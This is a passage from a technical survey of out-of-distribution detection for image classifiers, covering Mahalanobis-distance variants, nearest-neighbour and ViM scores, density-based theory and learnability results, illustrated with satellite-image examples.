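Plain Mahalanobis distance often fails on near OOD images. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined this in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, using CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They split the distance into a sum over directions, Σ *l*_d²/λ_d, where *l*_d is the image's deviation from the mean along direction *d* and λ_d is the variance there. OOD images deviated more than ID images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the other directions the two groups deviated about equally, and these many uninformative terms obscured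 the difference in the total.

Their relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

*S*(*x*) = min over *c* of [MD_c(*z*) − MD₀(*z*)]

MD₀ is the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all training embeddings without their labels. In directions unrelated to class, MD_c and MD₀ are nearly equal, so they cancel when MD₀ is subtracted from MD_c. This subtraction applies the likelihood ratio from the previous section to embeddings instead of pixels. It raised the AUROC in this experiment from 74.9% to 81.0%.

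Adding a second class to the two-dimensional example shows what the subtraction can lose. If the new class has the same size and spread as the first and is centred on (10, 0), the mean of all the training embeddings is (5, 0). Their variance in the first entry is 29, of which 4 comes from the spread within each class and 25 from the gap between the classes. Their variance in the second entry is still 0.25.

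| Point | MD to nearest class | MD₀ to all data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a class centre | 0 | 0.86 | −0.86 |
| (3, 0) | 2.25 | 0.14 | 2.11 |
| (5, 0), halfway between classes | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| (0, 1.5) | 9 | 9.86 | −0.86 |

The relative distance flags the point halfway between the classes, as a near-OOD detector should. But it treats (0, 1.5), the point with the largest plain distance, as no more unusual than a class centre. An image that is odd in a way unrelated to the classes, perhaps because of a sensor fault, could go undetected for the same reason.

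Plain Mahalanobis distance can also get worse at detection as training continues. Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify DNA sequences. Between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, while the AUROC of plain distance fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. An operator who used plain distance and kept the most accurate version of the network would therefore have had a worse detector. The relative distance improved along with accuracy and then levelled off.

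### Dropping the length of the embedding

If a class's embeddings follow a Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, nearly all of them should have about the same length ‖*z*‖, the square root of the sum of an embedding's squared entries. Müller and Hein found that this fails badly for some strong classifiers. In SwinV2-B, an image transformer with 1,024-entry embeddings, lengths varied widely within and between classes.

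Embedding length also distorted the scores. Images with short embeddings got low distances whether they were ID or OOD, so the detector accepted many of the OOD ones. Müller and Hein say this is why Mahalanobis detectors often miss plain black or single-colour images, which activate a network only weakly. A blank tile from a failed download might be accepted for the same reason.

Müller and Hein's fix, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length, ẑ = *z*/‖*z*‖, and then applies Lee and colleagues' formula with means and covariance recomputed from the rescaled vectors. The embeddings (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so only direction matters. Müller and Hein measured how far each class's spread departed from the shared covariance, where zero is perfect agreement. Rescaling reduced the departure from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for another transformer,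 DeiT3. The departure stayed at 0.05 for a vision transformer whose embeddings already fitted the assumption. Detection improved consistently across 44 ImageNet models.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, made the rescaling adjustable by using φ_β(*z*) = *z*/‖*z*‖^β. Setting β = 0 leaves the embedding unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. The best β differed between networks. They chose it using only ID data, by combining an estimate of how many directions the embeddings vary in locally with a measure of how quickly the within-class variances fall off. The chosen β usually beat both fixed settings.

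### Nearest neighbours

Dropping the Gaussian assumption altogether is also possible. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on their embeddings and rejected normality for each class. They proposed keeping the training embeddings and scoring a new image by the distance to its *k*-th nearest one:

*S*(*x*) = ‖ẑ − ẑ₍ₖ₎‖

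Here ẑ is the new embedding divided by its length, and ẑ₍ₖ₎ is the *k*-th closest training embedding, rescaled the same way. Using the *k*-th neighbour instead of the first prevents a single odd training image from making an unfamiliar image look ordinary. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet.

Nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance can give different results when a class forms two separate clusters. Annual cropland, for example, might be bare soil in some training tiles and green in others. The class mean then falls between the clusters, where there may be no training tiles. A tile at the mean would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero and so count as typical, even though its nearest neighbours would be far away.

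The nearest-neighbour distance also adapts to uneven spread without a covariance matrix. In the two-dimensional example, before any rescaling, many training points surround (3, 0) and few lie near (0, 1.5), so the nearest-neighbour distance, like the Mahalanobis distance, would rank (0, 1.5) as more unusual.

Rescaling embeddings to the same length is essential here. In the ImageNet experiment of Sun and colleagues, FPR95 was about 60 percentage points higher without it. They found that ID embeddings tended to be longer than OOD embeddings, which puts ID images far apart when distances are measured without rescaling. Müller and Hein dispute that ID embeddings are longer in general, but they also found that using length hurts detection more than it helps.

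*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes setting the threshold by computing each reference image's distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour and taking a chosen percentile of these distances, such as the 95th.

### Class scores and activation clipping

The usual baselines for all these methods are output-based. The classification layer computes a score *l*_i = *w*_iᵀ*z* + *b*_i for each class *i*, where *w*_i and *b*_i are learned weights. The highest softmax probability is one baseline. The energy score uses the raw class scores instead:

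*S*(*x*) = −ln Σ e^(*l*_i)

Two images with class scores of (12, 2, 2) and (5, −5, −5) have identical softmax probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The energy score also depends on their overall size. It is about −12 for the first image and −5 for the second, so an energy detector rates the second as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

Activation clipping, or ReAct, changes the embedding before the classification layer uses it. OOD images can produce extremely high activations in a few entries, which can raise the score of a wrong class. ReAct replaces every entry above a limit with the limit itself, then computes the energy score from the clipped embedding. The limit is a percentile of the activations on ID data and may need adjusting for each network. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports using the 99th percentile instead of the originally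 recommended 90th. Even with this change, ReAct did no better than chance on RepVGG, a convolutional network, with an average AUROC of 49%, compared with 76% for energy alone.

Sun and colleagues also combined clipping with nearest neighbours on ImageNet, which reduced FPR95 from 38.5% to 26.5%. Clipping can therefore help distance-based detectors as well as output-based ones.

### Combining distance with class scores

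A classification layer discards much of the embedding. In the ten-class land-cover model, the weight vectors span at most ten of the embedding's 2,048 dimensions. The embedding can change by any amount along the other 2,038 or more dimensions without changing any class score.

Wang and colleagues designed ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, to recover some of that information. ("Logit" is another word for a raw class score.) It has four steps:

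1. Shift the embedding space so that the bias terms *b*_i vanish, by measuring every embedding from the point *o* = −(*W*ᵀ)⁺*b*. *W* holds the class weight vectors, and ⁺ marks a generalised inverse.
2. Find the *D* directions that account for most of the variation in the training embeddings. These span the principal space.
3. For a new image, compute the residual *r*(*x*), the length of the part of its embedding that lies outside the principal space.
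4. Multiply the residual by a constant α to get the score of an imaginary extra class, and apply softmax to all the classes together.

The probability of the extra class is the suspicion score:

ViM(*x*) = e^(α*r*(*x*)) / (Σ e^(*l*_i) + e^(α*r*(*x*)))

The constant α is the average top class score of the training images divided by their average residual, which puts the extra class on the same scale as the real ones. If those averages are 10 and 0.4, α is 25. If the wide axis of the two-dimensional example is the principal space, (3, 0) has a residual of 0 and (0, 1.5) has a residual of 1.5. The extra class then scores 0 for (3, 0) and 25 × 1.5 = 37.5 for (0, 1.5). With a top class score of 10 for both points, the extra class's probability is close to zero for the first and close to 100% for the second.

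ViM ranks images in the same order as α*r*(*x*) − ln Σ e^(*l*_i), the scaled residual plus the energy score. The two terms are good at detecting different images. With BiT, a convolutional network for ImageNet, the residual alone detected close-up photographs of textures far better than any output-based score, but it did far worse than the best of those scores on iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals. The iNaturalist images had an average residual of 4.65, compared with 8.16 for the textures, and ViM's gain was also smaller on them.

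The residual and the relative Mahalanobis distance rely on nearly opposite parts of the embedding. The residual uses only directions in which the training data hardly vary, while the relative distance tends to cancel them because Ren and colleagues found little useful information there. Janiak and colleagues recomputed the score for many networks from only the high-variance or only the low-variance directions, and found that which set worked better depended on the network. A vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K worked best with mainly low-variance directions, while some other networks needed only a few high-variance ones.

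### The layer and the pooling

Most detectors use the last hidden layer. Earlier layers respond more to edges, colours and textures, while later layers respond more to features that separate the training classes. An image with a strange texture but familiar content may therefore stand out only in the early layers.

Lee and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distance at every block of their networks and combined the distances in a sum with learned weights. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, scores from early blocks often detected images from other datasets better than scores from the last block. Using all the blocks raised the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 93.9% to 98.4%.

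Wang and colleagues found the opposite with BiT on ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance averaged 56% AUROC when it included lower layers and 87% with the last layer alone. The experiments used different networks, image sizes and OOD data, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Müller and Hein report that researchers have since settled on the last hidden layer. That default comes from work on photographs with unfamiliar classes, and it may work less well for haze or a new sensor. TARDIS, Ekim and colleagues' detector for satellite models, also uses internal activations.

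Some training methods add a small network, called a projection head, after the embedding. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, the head's output had 128 entries and the embedding had 2,048. Detectors identified OOD images better using the embedding on every test set, probably because it retains more information.

Convolutional layers produce a separate vector for each position in the image, and pooling turns this grid into one vector. Lee and colleagues averaged over positions. In a 7 by 7 grid, a small flooded corner that raises one entry by 10 at a single position raises that entry's average by only 10/49, or about 0.2. Averaging therefore works better for changes that affect the whole tile, such as haze, than for small objects. Taking the maximum would preserve the full 10, but would also make the embedding sensitive to any single bright roof or artefact.

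### The encoder

The encoder, the network that computes the embedding, doesn't have to be the deployed classifier. Its training determines which differences between images the embedding preserves. A supervised encoder learns from class labels and may discard information that doesn't help separate the classes. For example, a crop classifier that must recognise maize in every season benefits from ignoring season.

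A self-supervised encoder learns without labels, often by giving similar embeddings to altered copies of one image and different embeddings to different images. It can retain more of the image than an encoder trained with labels, but it learns to ignore the alterations. If training randomly changes the colours, the embedding may carry little information about colour. An image-text encoder, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learns to match photographs with their captions, so it mainly retains what captions mention.

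Ren and colleagues compared several encoders on the same task, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The figures are AUROCs.

| Encoder | Training | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | CIFAR-100 only, with labels | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| BiT | Large labelled photograph collection | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| Vision transformer | Large labelled photograph collection | 67.2% | 79.9% |
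| CLIP | Photographs with captions | 71.4% | 81.8% |
| Vision transformer | Large collection, then CIFAR-100 | 94.4% | 93.1% |

Three of these encoders were never trained on CIFAR-100, but with the relative distance they did about as well as the purpose-built network or better. Fine-tuning the vision transformer on the ID classes had a much larger effect than the choice of distance. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes features unrelated to the task, so the background term has little left to correct.

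The "unfamiliar" classes in these results may not have been unfamiliar to the pretrained encoders, because a large photograph collection probably contains many objects that also appear in CIFAR-10. With a pretrained encoder, "in-distribution" effectively means "similar to the reference images in the feature bank".

A network's classification accuracy is a poor guide to how well detectors work on its embeddings. SwinV2-B classifies ImageNet more accurately than the vision transformer that Müller and Hein compared it with (87.1% against 84.5%). But on NINCO, a set of photographs of classes absent from ImageNet, plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 58.2% with SwinV2-B and 31.3% with the vision transformer (lower is better). Janiak and colleagues likewise found that an accuracy advantage of more than ten percentage points often brought no improvement in detection. In their study, relative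 Mahalanobis distance helped most with encoders not fine-tuned on ImageNet, and sometimes brought them level with fine-tuned versions.

The training objective affects detection even when the architecture and data stay the same. When Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the standard classification loss, nearest-neighbour detection had an FPR95 of 29.2%. Training the same network with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, reduced it to 11.1%. This improvement requires retraining the network, so it isn't available when the model is frozen.

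With an image-text encoder, an operator can also detect out-of-distribution images using only a list of class names, without any training images. *In or Out?* (2023) describes maximum concept matching, a score designed for CLIP. The detector embeds each class name as text, measures the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and each name's embedding, and applies softmax to the similarities. A low maximum suggests that the image is out of distribution. The method can work only as well as the encoder matches images to class names, and an encoder trained on captioned photographs is likely to do this badly for infrared or radar imagery.

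### Stray training images and uneven classes

Several refinements from 2025 and 2026 fix specific weaknesses in the stored data. One weakness is that some training embeddings lie far from the rest. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that these extreme embeddings could be closer to near-OOD images than to ordinary ID images, which makes the near-OOD images look familiar. For each entry of the embedding, their method computes the average over the training images, finds the deviation from it that a chosen percentage of them stay within, and moves any value beyond that limit back to it.

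Clipping extreme values in the stored training embeddings can keep a stray training image from making an OOD image look familiar. If one entry averages 0 and is clipped at 2, a stray training value of 7 becomes 2, and its distance from an OOD image's value of 6.5 grows from 0.5 to 4.5. On iNaturalist photographs, this clipping reduced the FPR95 of nearest-neighbour detection by 5.65 percentage points. ReAct, by contrast, clips the new image's activations to correct its class scores. Clipping the stored embeddings could be a problem for operators whose training data include rare but legitimate scenes. For example, the few snow-covered tiles in a land-cover dataset could have extreme embeddings, and clipping them would make new snowy tiles look less familiar.

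Another weakness is the shared covariance matrix. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the matrix instead of the embeddings. On OpenOOD's near-OOD sets, this raised the average AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance from 68.8% to 79.8% for a ResNet18, so the choice of covariance mattered about as much there as the background term did for Ren and colleagues.

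Prototype methods represent each class by several typical vectors, called prototypes, instead of one mean. This helps with varied classes, such as cropland that is sometimes green and sometimes bare. Earlier versions gave every class the same number of prototypes, although open water may need only one or two and a residential area many more. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), Peng, Zhou and colleagues examined a model with six prototypes per class and found 55 pairs in which prototypes of different classes had practically merged, for instance between leopards and tigers.

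APEX chooses the number of prototypes separately for each class. Before training, it groups the class's embeddings into different numbers of clusters and picks the number that best balances fit against complexity. At detection time, it divides the Mahalanobis distance to each class by a factor that grows with the quality of that class's prototypes. In *How to Achieve Prototypical Birth and Death for OOD Detection?*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a related method that changes the number during training. It splits a prototype in two when the images around it are too spread out, and deletes one that lies too close to another class. Both methods train the network itself, so an operator cannot add them to a model that is already in use.

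### Memory, computation and data

The detectors differ greatly in how much they store. The table gives estimates for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet (1.28 million images in 1,000 classes), with 2,048-entry embeddings and four bytes per number.

| Detector | What it stores | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy | Nothing | 0 |
| ReAct | One limit | A few bytes |
| ViM | 1,000 principal directions, the shift *o* and α | 8 MB |
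| Mahalanobis, Mahalanobis++ | 1,000 class means and one matrix | 25 MB |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one mean and a second matrix | 42 MB |
| Nearest neighbours, full bank | 1.28 million embeddings | 10.5 GB |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of the bank | 12,800 embeddings | 105 MB |

The full bank is large, but Sun and colleagues found that a small sample of it worked about as well. With a random 1% of the ImageNet embeddings and *k* reduced from 1,000 to 10, FPR95 was 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full bank. A satellite operator may not need to shrink the bank at all, since the embeddings of EuroSAT's 27,000 tiles would take up only about 220 MB.

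These detectors also need only modest computation. Sun and colleagues measured 7.0 milliseconds per image for a ResNet50 with the softmax score, and 10.3 milliseconds with a nearest-neighbour search through the full bank. With 1% of the bank, the search added no measurable time. Their Mahalanobis detector took 35.8 milliseconds, probably because of how it was implemented. Transforming the embedding once with a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix and comparing it with 1,000 class means takes about 6 million multiplications, while the network needs roughly 4 billion. Lee and colleagues also propose an optional step that slightly changes each image's pixels to lower its distance before scoring. This step requires a backward pass through the network, so it takes considerably more computation.

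The amount of training data can limit these methods more than memory does. The Mahalanobis formula uses the inverse of the covariance matrix *V*, but *V* has no inverse if there are fewer training images than entries in the embedding. EuroSAT has about 2,700 tiles per class, so a separate 2,048 by 2,048 matrix for each class would be barely invertible and very noisy. This is a practical reason to share one matrix across classes. Mahalanobis distance also needs class labels, and ViM needs a classification layer. Nearest-neighbour detection needs neither, so it also works with an encoder that has no classifier.

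## What theory says each approach can and cannot detect

Theorists have looked for detector failures that would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. They began with detectors that estimate how probable an image is.

### Density depends on the coordinates

An operator wants to know whether an image is more likely to come from the training distribution or from some other one. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

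*p*(OOD|*x*) / *p*(ID|*x*) = [π / (1 − π)] · *p*(*x*|OOD) / *p*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the density of the training distribution and π is the share of arriving images that are OOD. The factor in square brackets is the same for every image, so the ratio *p*(*x*|OOD)/*p*(*x*) determines which image is more suspicious. A likelihood detector estimates only the denominator. Li and colleagues argue that, in general, knowing the denominator gives no information about the ratio.

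Density also depends on how the image is stored. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the same correction for stretching and squeezing that Glow uses to compute a likelihood. An invertible change of coordinates raises the density where it pushes points together and lowers it where it spreads them apart. For example, some users of satellite radar images store the returned power *x*, and others store its logarithm. Suppose the power has density e^(−*x*) for ID pixels and ½e^(−*x*/2) for OOD pixels. Switching to the natural logarithm multiplies both densities by *x*.

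| Pixel | ID density, stored as power | ID density, stored as logarithm | OOD density / ID density, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 0.05 (dark) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| *x* = 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

A detector that flags low density scores the brighter pixel as more anomalous in the first format and the darker pixel as more anomalous in the second. The ratio ranks them the same way in both formats because the factor *x* cancels.

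Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a detector's output should not change under any continuous invertible change of coordinates. Density-based detectors violate this principle. Under mild conditions, some invertible map gives the training distribution a uniform density of 1, so density no longer distinguishes unusual images from ordinary ones. Other maps can assign each point any chosen density. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) describes an example with two overlapping Gaussians, where a change of variables moves the anomalies out of the low-density region and a density-based search misses them.

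### A worse model that detects better

Li and colleagues show the same problem with one variable and no change of coordinates. The ID data follow *N*(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the OOD data follow *N*(2, 1). The detector models the ID data as *N*(μ, 1) and flags points far from μ, where the density is low. The best model of the ID data has μ = 0. The table adds other values of μ, with the AUROC calculated from the Gaussian formulas. The middle column is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model is from the true ID distribution.

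| μ | Divergence from the true ID distribution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 85.5% |
| −1 | 0.5 | 91.9% |
| towards −∞ | infinite | 92.1% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50.0% |

The perfect model rates *x* = −2.5 as more anomalous than *x* = 2, although the OOD distribution almost never produces −2.5. The true ratio of OOD to ID density is e^(2*x* − 2), which rises steadily with *x*, and a model with μ far to the left happens to rank points in that order. But a model with μ = 1, which is exactly as wrong as one with μ = −1, detects OOD inputs no better than chance. An operator who has only ID data can't tell which kind of error would help.

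The argument applies to embeddings as well. *FLatS* (2023) notes that most distance-based detectors estimate ID density and treat the OOD density as uniform. Mahalanobis distance, for example, comes from a Gaussian model of each class. Li and colleagues fitted that model to the ImageNet embeddings of a ResNet-50, then deliberately worsened the fit to ID data by moving the covariance matrix step by step towards the identity matrix. As the fit worsened, the AUROC improved on ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000.

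If the OOD density were known, a test on its ratio to the in-distribution density would catch the most OOD images for any given false-alarm rate, by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues on these grounds that the likelihood ratio is the principled method rather than a repair of likelihood, and that successful detectors differ mainly in how they construct the OOD distribution. Ren and colleagues use a background model for this, and Serrà and colleagues use an image compressor.

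*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains why even a crude second distribution can help. If the incoming images follow some distribution *Q*, their average negative log-likelihood under a model *P* is

H(*Q*) + KL(*Q* ‖ *P*)

where H(*Q*) is the entropy of *Q*, roughly how varied and detailed its images are, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Simple images such as house numbers have low entropy, which can outweigh a large divergence and make them look familiar. Subtracting the average negative log-likelihood under a reference model *R* leaves KL(*Q* ‖ *P*) − KL(*Q* ‖ *R*), and the entropy is gone. The result is useful only if *R* is a reasonable stand-in for whatever *Q* turns out to be.

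### The most probable image is one nobody sees

An image can also have high density without being typical, as the coin tosses in the section on input-space detectors showed. If a model treats an image as *d* independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest at the origin. But the squared length of a random draw is a sum of *d* terms that average 1 each, so nearly all draws lie at a distance close to √*d* from the origin. For a tile of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, *d* is 196,608 and √*d* is about 443, and the lengths vary around that by only about 0.7. The origin corresponds to a tile on which every pixel has exactly its average value. This tile has the highest density under the model, but the model would practically never produce it.

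*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) starts from this gap, as does the typicality test of Nalisnick and colleagues, which would flag the blank tile. Li and colleagues object that length is an arbitrary choice of property to check. The coordinates of a random draw also have an average very close to 0, and the origin is typical by that standard. The point (1, 1, …, 1) has length exactly √*d*, so it passes the test on length, but its average is 443 standard deviations from the expected value. The choice of coordinates affects typicality too. When Le Lan and Dinh map the data to a uniform distribution, the typicality test accepts everything.

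### The reply: real OOD images have density zero

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, defend density as a way to detect OOD images. They argue that house numbers get high likelihoods because the trained models are wrong. A collection of animal and vehicle photographs would not contain a house number however many images it held. The two distributions therefore have disjoint supports, meaning that no image can come from both. The true density *p*(*x*) is then zero for every OOD image and positive for every ID image, so a perfect density model would reach an AUROC of 100%. A change of coordinates doesn't affect this result, because it leaves zero densities at zero.

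Zhang and colleagues agree that density is not enough when the supports overlap. They prove that every test then makes some errors, and that a wrong model proportional to *p*(*x*)/*p*(*x*|OOD) can detect better than the true density. The second result generalises the Gaussian example. The two camps' results are compatible, because the defence of density rests on non-overlapping supports, whereas Le Lan and Dinh assume a training density above zero everywhere and Li and colleagues' two Gaussians overlap everywhere. The camps disagree about whether the OOD images an operator meets could have come from the training distribution.

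For satellite images, the answer depends on the type of shift. A forest tile from eastern Europe may be indistinguishable from one in the western training set, so under domain shift the supports overlap and the ratio matters. Images of open sea probably lie outside the support of a training set with no water in it. Even then, a real detector falls short of the theorem's guarantee, because its density model has to be accurate in regions where it had no training images. Zhang and colleagues show that a model can generate good images, assign high likelihood to held-out ID data and still fail to detect OOD data.

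### An embedding can lose the evidence

A separate argument applies only to detectors that score an image from the network's embedding or output. Their scores have the form *S*(*x*) = *g*(*e*(*x*)), where *e* computes the embedding and *g* is a function such as Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance or energy. Two images with the same embedding therefore get the same score, whatever *g* is.

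Suppose an encoder that has learned to tell forest from bare soil outputs only a tile's near-infrared brightness minus its red brightness, because plants reflect much more infrared than red. A clear tile with red 0.1 and infrared 0.5 and a hazy tile with red 0.3 and infrared 0.7 both have the embedding 0.4. A detector on the pixels could detect that the hazy tile is brighter in both bands, but no detector on the embedding could distinguish the two tiles.

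Large networks rarely give two images exactly the same embedding, but a weaker form of the argument still holds. Suppose 30% of the OOD images have embeddings distributed just like those of ID images, and the other 70% can be separated perfectly. The best AUROC any *g* can reach is then 0.7 × 100% + 0.3 × 50% = 85%. For any *g*, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts at least 28.5% of the OOD images.

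Whether this happens in practice depends on whether training gives the network a reason to keep the evidence. Li and colleagues argue that it does not for classifiers trained only on ID classes, and their measurements of overlapping features on photographs support this. Similarly, a land-cover classifier could tell fields from forest by the fields' smoother texture, and so place a lake, which is even smoother, among the fields.

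Defenders of embeddings can reply that the operator may take the embedding from another encoder with broader training, which is more likely to keep the relevant difference. Li and colleagues accept that larger models and more varied training data help, though slowly. Defenders can also argue that discarding information is sometimes useful. Li and colleagues describe a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A generative model that learns the frequency of each breed would typically assign any given dog a likelihood 100 times lower than that of any given cat, which doesn't help someone looking for images that show neither. A representation that records only "dog" or "cat" suits that purpose better. Likewise, ignoring the direction of ploughing improves a satellite detector if the operator doesn't care about ploughing.

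Pixel-based detectors also miss some distributions, because every score reduces an image to one number. Zhang and colleagues prove that any test on single images does no better than random guessing against some other distribution, even if the test uses the exact training density. Suppose the training distribution produces four tiles with probability 0.25 each, and another distribution produces only the first tile. Every image from either source has probability 0.25 under the training distribution, so a likelihood detector cannot distinguish the two distributions. The operator of a pixel-based detector can still choose another score, but no score computed from the embedding can recover a difference that the embedding has lost.

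The loss of information in the embedding also matters more for some shifts than for others. If a hazy forest tile has the same embedding as a clear one, the classifier gives both the same label, which is probably right. If a lake has the same embedding as a field, the lake's label is wrong and the embedding-space detector cannot detect the error.

### Many dimensions dilute a distance

The two arguments so far concern only whether information is present or absent. A detector can also fail when the evidence is present but obscured by thousands of irrelevant measurements.

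Suppose the pixel values of a tile are independent Gaussians, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and the detector scores each tile by its squared distance from the average image, Σ *x*ᵢ². Up to a constant, this score is twice the negative log-likelihood, so a perfect density model would rank tiles in the same order. Each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the score for a 256 by 256 tile in three colours has mean 196,608 and standard deviation √(2 × 196,608), or about 627.

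A shift that moves the tile by a vector δ raises the average score by ‖δ‖², the squared length of δ. If the tile changes by three standard deviations along one direction, the score rises by 9, far below its standard deviation of 627. If every pixel value changes by a tenth of a standard deviation, the score rises by 196,608 × 0.01 = 1,966, about three times that standard deviation. If an encoder keeps only 16 directions, including the one that changed, and each still has variance 1, the standard deviation of the squared distance falls to √32, or about 5.7. The same increase of 9 is then about 1.6 standard deviations, which is much easier to detect.

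| Change | Space in which the detector measures distance | Rise in average score | Rise in standard deviations | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations along one direction | 196,608 pixel values | 9 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1 standard deviations in every pixel value | 196,608 pixel values | 1,966 | 3.1 | 99% |
| 3 standard deviations along one direction | Embedding with 2,048 entries | 9 | 0.14 | 54% |
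| 3 standard deviations along one direction | Embedding with 16 entries | 9 | 1.6 | 81% |

Thin haze, a lower sun or a recalibrated sensor resembles the second row, because each alters the whole tile slightly. A small object, or a new crop that differs from known fields in one particular pattern, is more like the other rows. A structure covering 8 by 8 pixels that is one standard deviation brighter in all three colours adds 192 to the pixel score, about 0.3 of the score's standard deviation. By this reasoning, pixel-based detectors should suit faint changes across the whole image, and embedding-based detectors should suit specific changes of content.

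The 2,048-entry row shows that a ResNet50's embedding is still large enough to hide the change. Li and colleagues found this dilution in real embeddings. Limiting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. However, they could identify those directions only by using OOD data, and the best directions for one OOD dataset did worse on others.

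The calculation also assumes that the encoder keeps the direction in which the input changed. Sixteen random directions would preserve on average only 16/196,608 of the added 9. An encoder trained to ignore brightness could similarly hide the haze in the second row.

The weakest assumption is that pixels are independent. Neighbouring pixels in a satellite image are usually alike, and the three colours tend to rise and fall together. In an extreme case, each block of 16 by 16 pixels would have a single value in all three colours. The tile would then consist of 256 independent numbers, each counted 768 times, and the standard deviation of the score would be 768 × √512, about 17,400 instead of 627. The haze in the second row would still add 1,966, but this previously obvious shift would be almost undetectable at only 0.11 standard deviations, because ordinary tiles differ in brightness from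 one block to the next.

Correlation between pixels can also make a shift easier to detect. If neighbouring pixels nearly always agree in the training images, faint stripes from a faulty sensor break that pattern, and a generative model that has learned it will assign the tile a very low likelihood. Pixel-based detectors may therefore be strongest on noise and sensor faults, while their performance on haze is less certain than the independent-pixel calculation suggests. Experiments are needed to measure how strong each effect is on real tiles.

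### What a guarantee would require

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when any training procedure can guarantee good detection. The procedure trains a classifier on *n* labelled ID images and no OOD images, and the classifier assigns each image to one of *K* known classes or to "unknown". Detection is learnable for a specified set of ID and OOD distribution pairs if some procedure's expected error approaches the lowest possible for its family of classifiers as *n* grows, with one bound on the gap that holds for every pair in the set. The paper assumes that OOD images belong to new classes, so its results cover only semantic shift.

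The first requirement follows from what the procedure cannot know. Let α be the share of OOD images in use, and let *R*ᵅ be the overall error, (1 − α) times the error on ID images plus α times the error on OOD images. For learning to be possible, the lowest achievable errors must satisfy

min *R*ᵅ = (1 − α) min *R*ⁱⁿ + α min *R*ᵒᵘᵗ for every α

The procedure isn't given α, so it must use the same classifier for every value of α. That classifier's error is linear in α, so it can match the best possible error at every α only if the best possible error is also linear in α.

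Overlap between ID and OOD data breaks this condition. Suppose all ID tiles are of type A, OOD tiles are half type A and half type B, and a fraction α of all tiles is OOD. Accepting type A and rejecting type B gives an error of α/2, while rejecting both gives 1 − α. The first choice is better until α reaches two thirds, so the lowest error rises up to that point and then falls. The right-hand side of the condition stays at zero, because accepting everything makes no errors on ID tiles and rejecting everything makes none on OOD tiles.

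Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable even over the set of all non-overlapping distributions if the family of classifiers has a finite VC dimension and can accept infinitely many different images. The VC dimension measures how many points a family can label in every possible way. It is normally finite for neural networks, and in ordinary classification a finite VC dimension normally makes learning possible.

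Fully connected networks can learn out-of-distribution detection only if the number of possible images is finite. Digital images meet this requirement, since a 256 by 256 tile with three 8-bit colours can take only 256^196,608 different values. But Fang and colleagues show that, with a single known class, the family of networks must then contain nearly every possible way of accepting and rejecting images. No network that anyone could build comes close to representing them all, because the number of possible images has more than 470,000 digits.

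Detection is learnable if OOD images always stay at least some fixed distance from every possible ID image, the known classes are learnable, and the space of images is closed and bounded. Under these conditions, nearest-neighbour detection approaches the best possible result as the training set grows. This is the far-OOD case. Near-OOD images may overlap with ID images, and Fang and colleagues leave open when detecting them is feasible.

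If the operator considers only a finite number of ID distributions, learnability requires a condition that Fang and colleagues call compatibility. For each ID distribution, a single classifier must perform nearly as well as possible both on the ID images and on every OOD distribution that might accompany them. ID data alone can't confirm that this condition holds.

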